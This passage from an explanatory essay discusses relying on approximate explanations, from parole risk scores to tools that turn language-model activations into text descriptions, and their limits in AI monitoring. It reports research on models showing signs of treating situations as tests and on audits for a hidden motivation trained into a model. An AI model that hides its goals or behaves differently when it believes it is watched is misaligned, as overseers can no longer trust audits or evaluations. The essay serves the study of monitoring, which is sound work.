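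Parole decisions meet almost none of the criteria for relying on an approximate explanation. An attribution shows how the model scored this prisoner compared with others, but the board has to judge what the prisoner will do. The company selling the model may have a commercial reason to make it look sensible. Delay can also do harm, because an unnecessary extra year in prison is an irreversible loss. The board can at least verify the prisoner's record and use a rule that the prisoner's lawyer can read, such as the four-line alternative to COMPAS.

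### Text translated from a language model's activity

The criteria also apply to newer tools that translate a language model's internal activity into text. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic uses such tools in monitoring its models but does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. One reason to want them is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so their written output may reveal less about what they are doing.

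Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes one such tool. A language model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers called activations. The tool uses two more copies of the model. One turns an activation into a short description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt activation closely matches the original.

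*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that activations rebuilt from the descriptions account for 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals. But the training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being true, and some are false. A description might name a particular king when the text mentions only his dynasty. The general theme is usually right, and claims that recur in the descriptions for neighbouring words are more likely to be true.

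The tool works well for debugging. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker, which led researchers to training examples that paired questions translated into English with answers left in their original language. The team could inspect those examples as evidence whether or not the descriptions were accurate.

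Anthropic notes that readers can check a claim about the input against the input itself, but can't check a claim about the model's reasoning this way. For example, the descriptions showed signs that the model treated the situation as a test in 26% of problems from a coding benchmark but in less than 1% of real conversations. There is no direct record of the model's beliefs to confirm those figures. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead made some tests more realistic and found that the signs became less common, which is useful but indirect support.

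Anthropic also tested the tool on a realistic task, in which automated auditors tried to identify a hidden motivation that researchers had trained into a model. Auditors succeeded less than 3% of the time without the tool and 12% to 15% of the time with it, so even with the tool they failed in at least 85% of attempts.

A failed search for a hidden motivation is weak evidence that a model is safe. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has one, and an audit would find it 15% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 8.6%. This estimate may be a little pessimistic, since an auditor could notice something odd without identifying the motivation behind it.

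Anthropic also has a stake in the results when it audits its own models. It has released the code and trained versions of the tool for several open models, so outsiders can test the method, but they can't use these to verify the results reported about Claude.

An explanation tool is most useful for raising alarms, if someone investigates them, and is a much weaker basis for giving an AI agent more freedom. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood, and that an agent with more access in a higher-stakes setting can do more harm. If an agent helps run a power grid, its operators should not let it shut down a substation just because a description of its activations is reassuring. Requiring an engineer to approve each shutdown would still offer some protection if the description were wrong.
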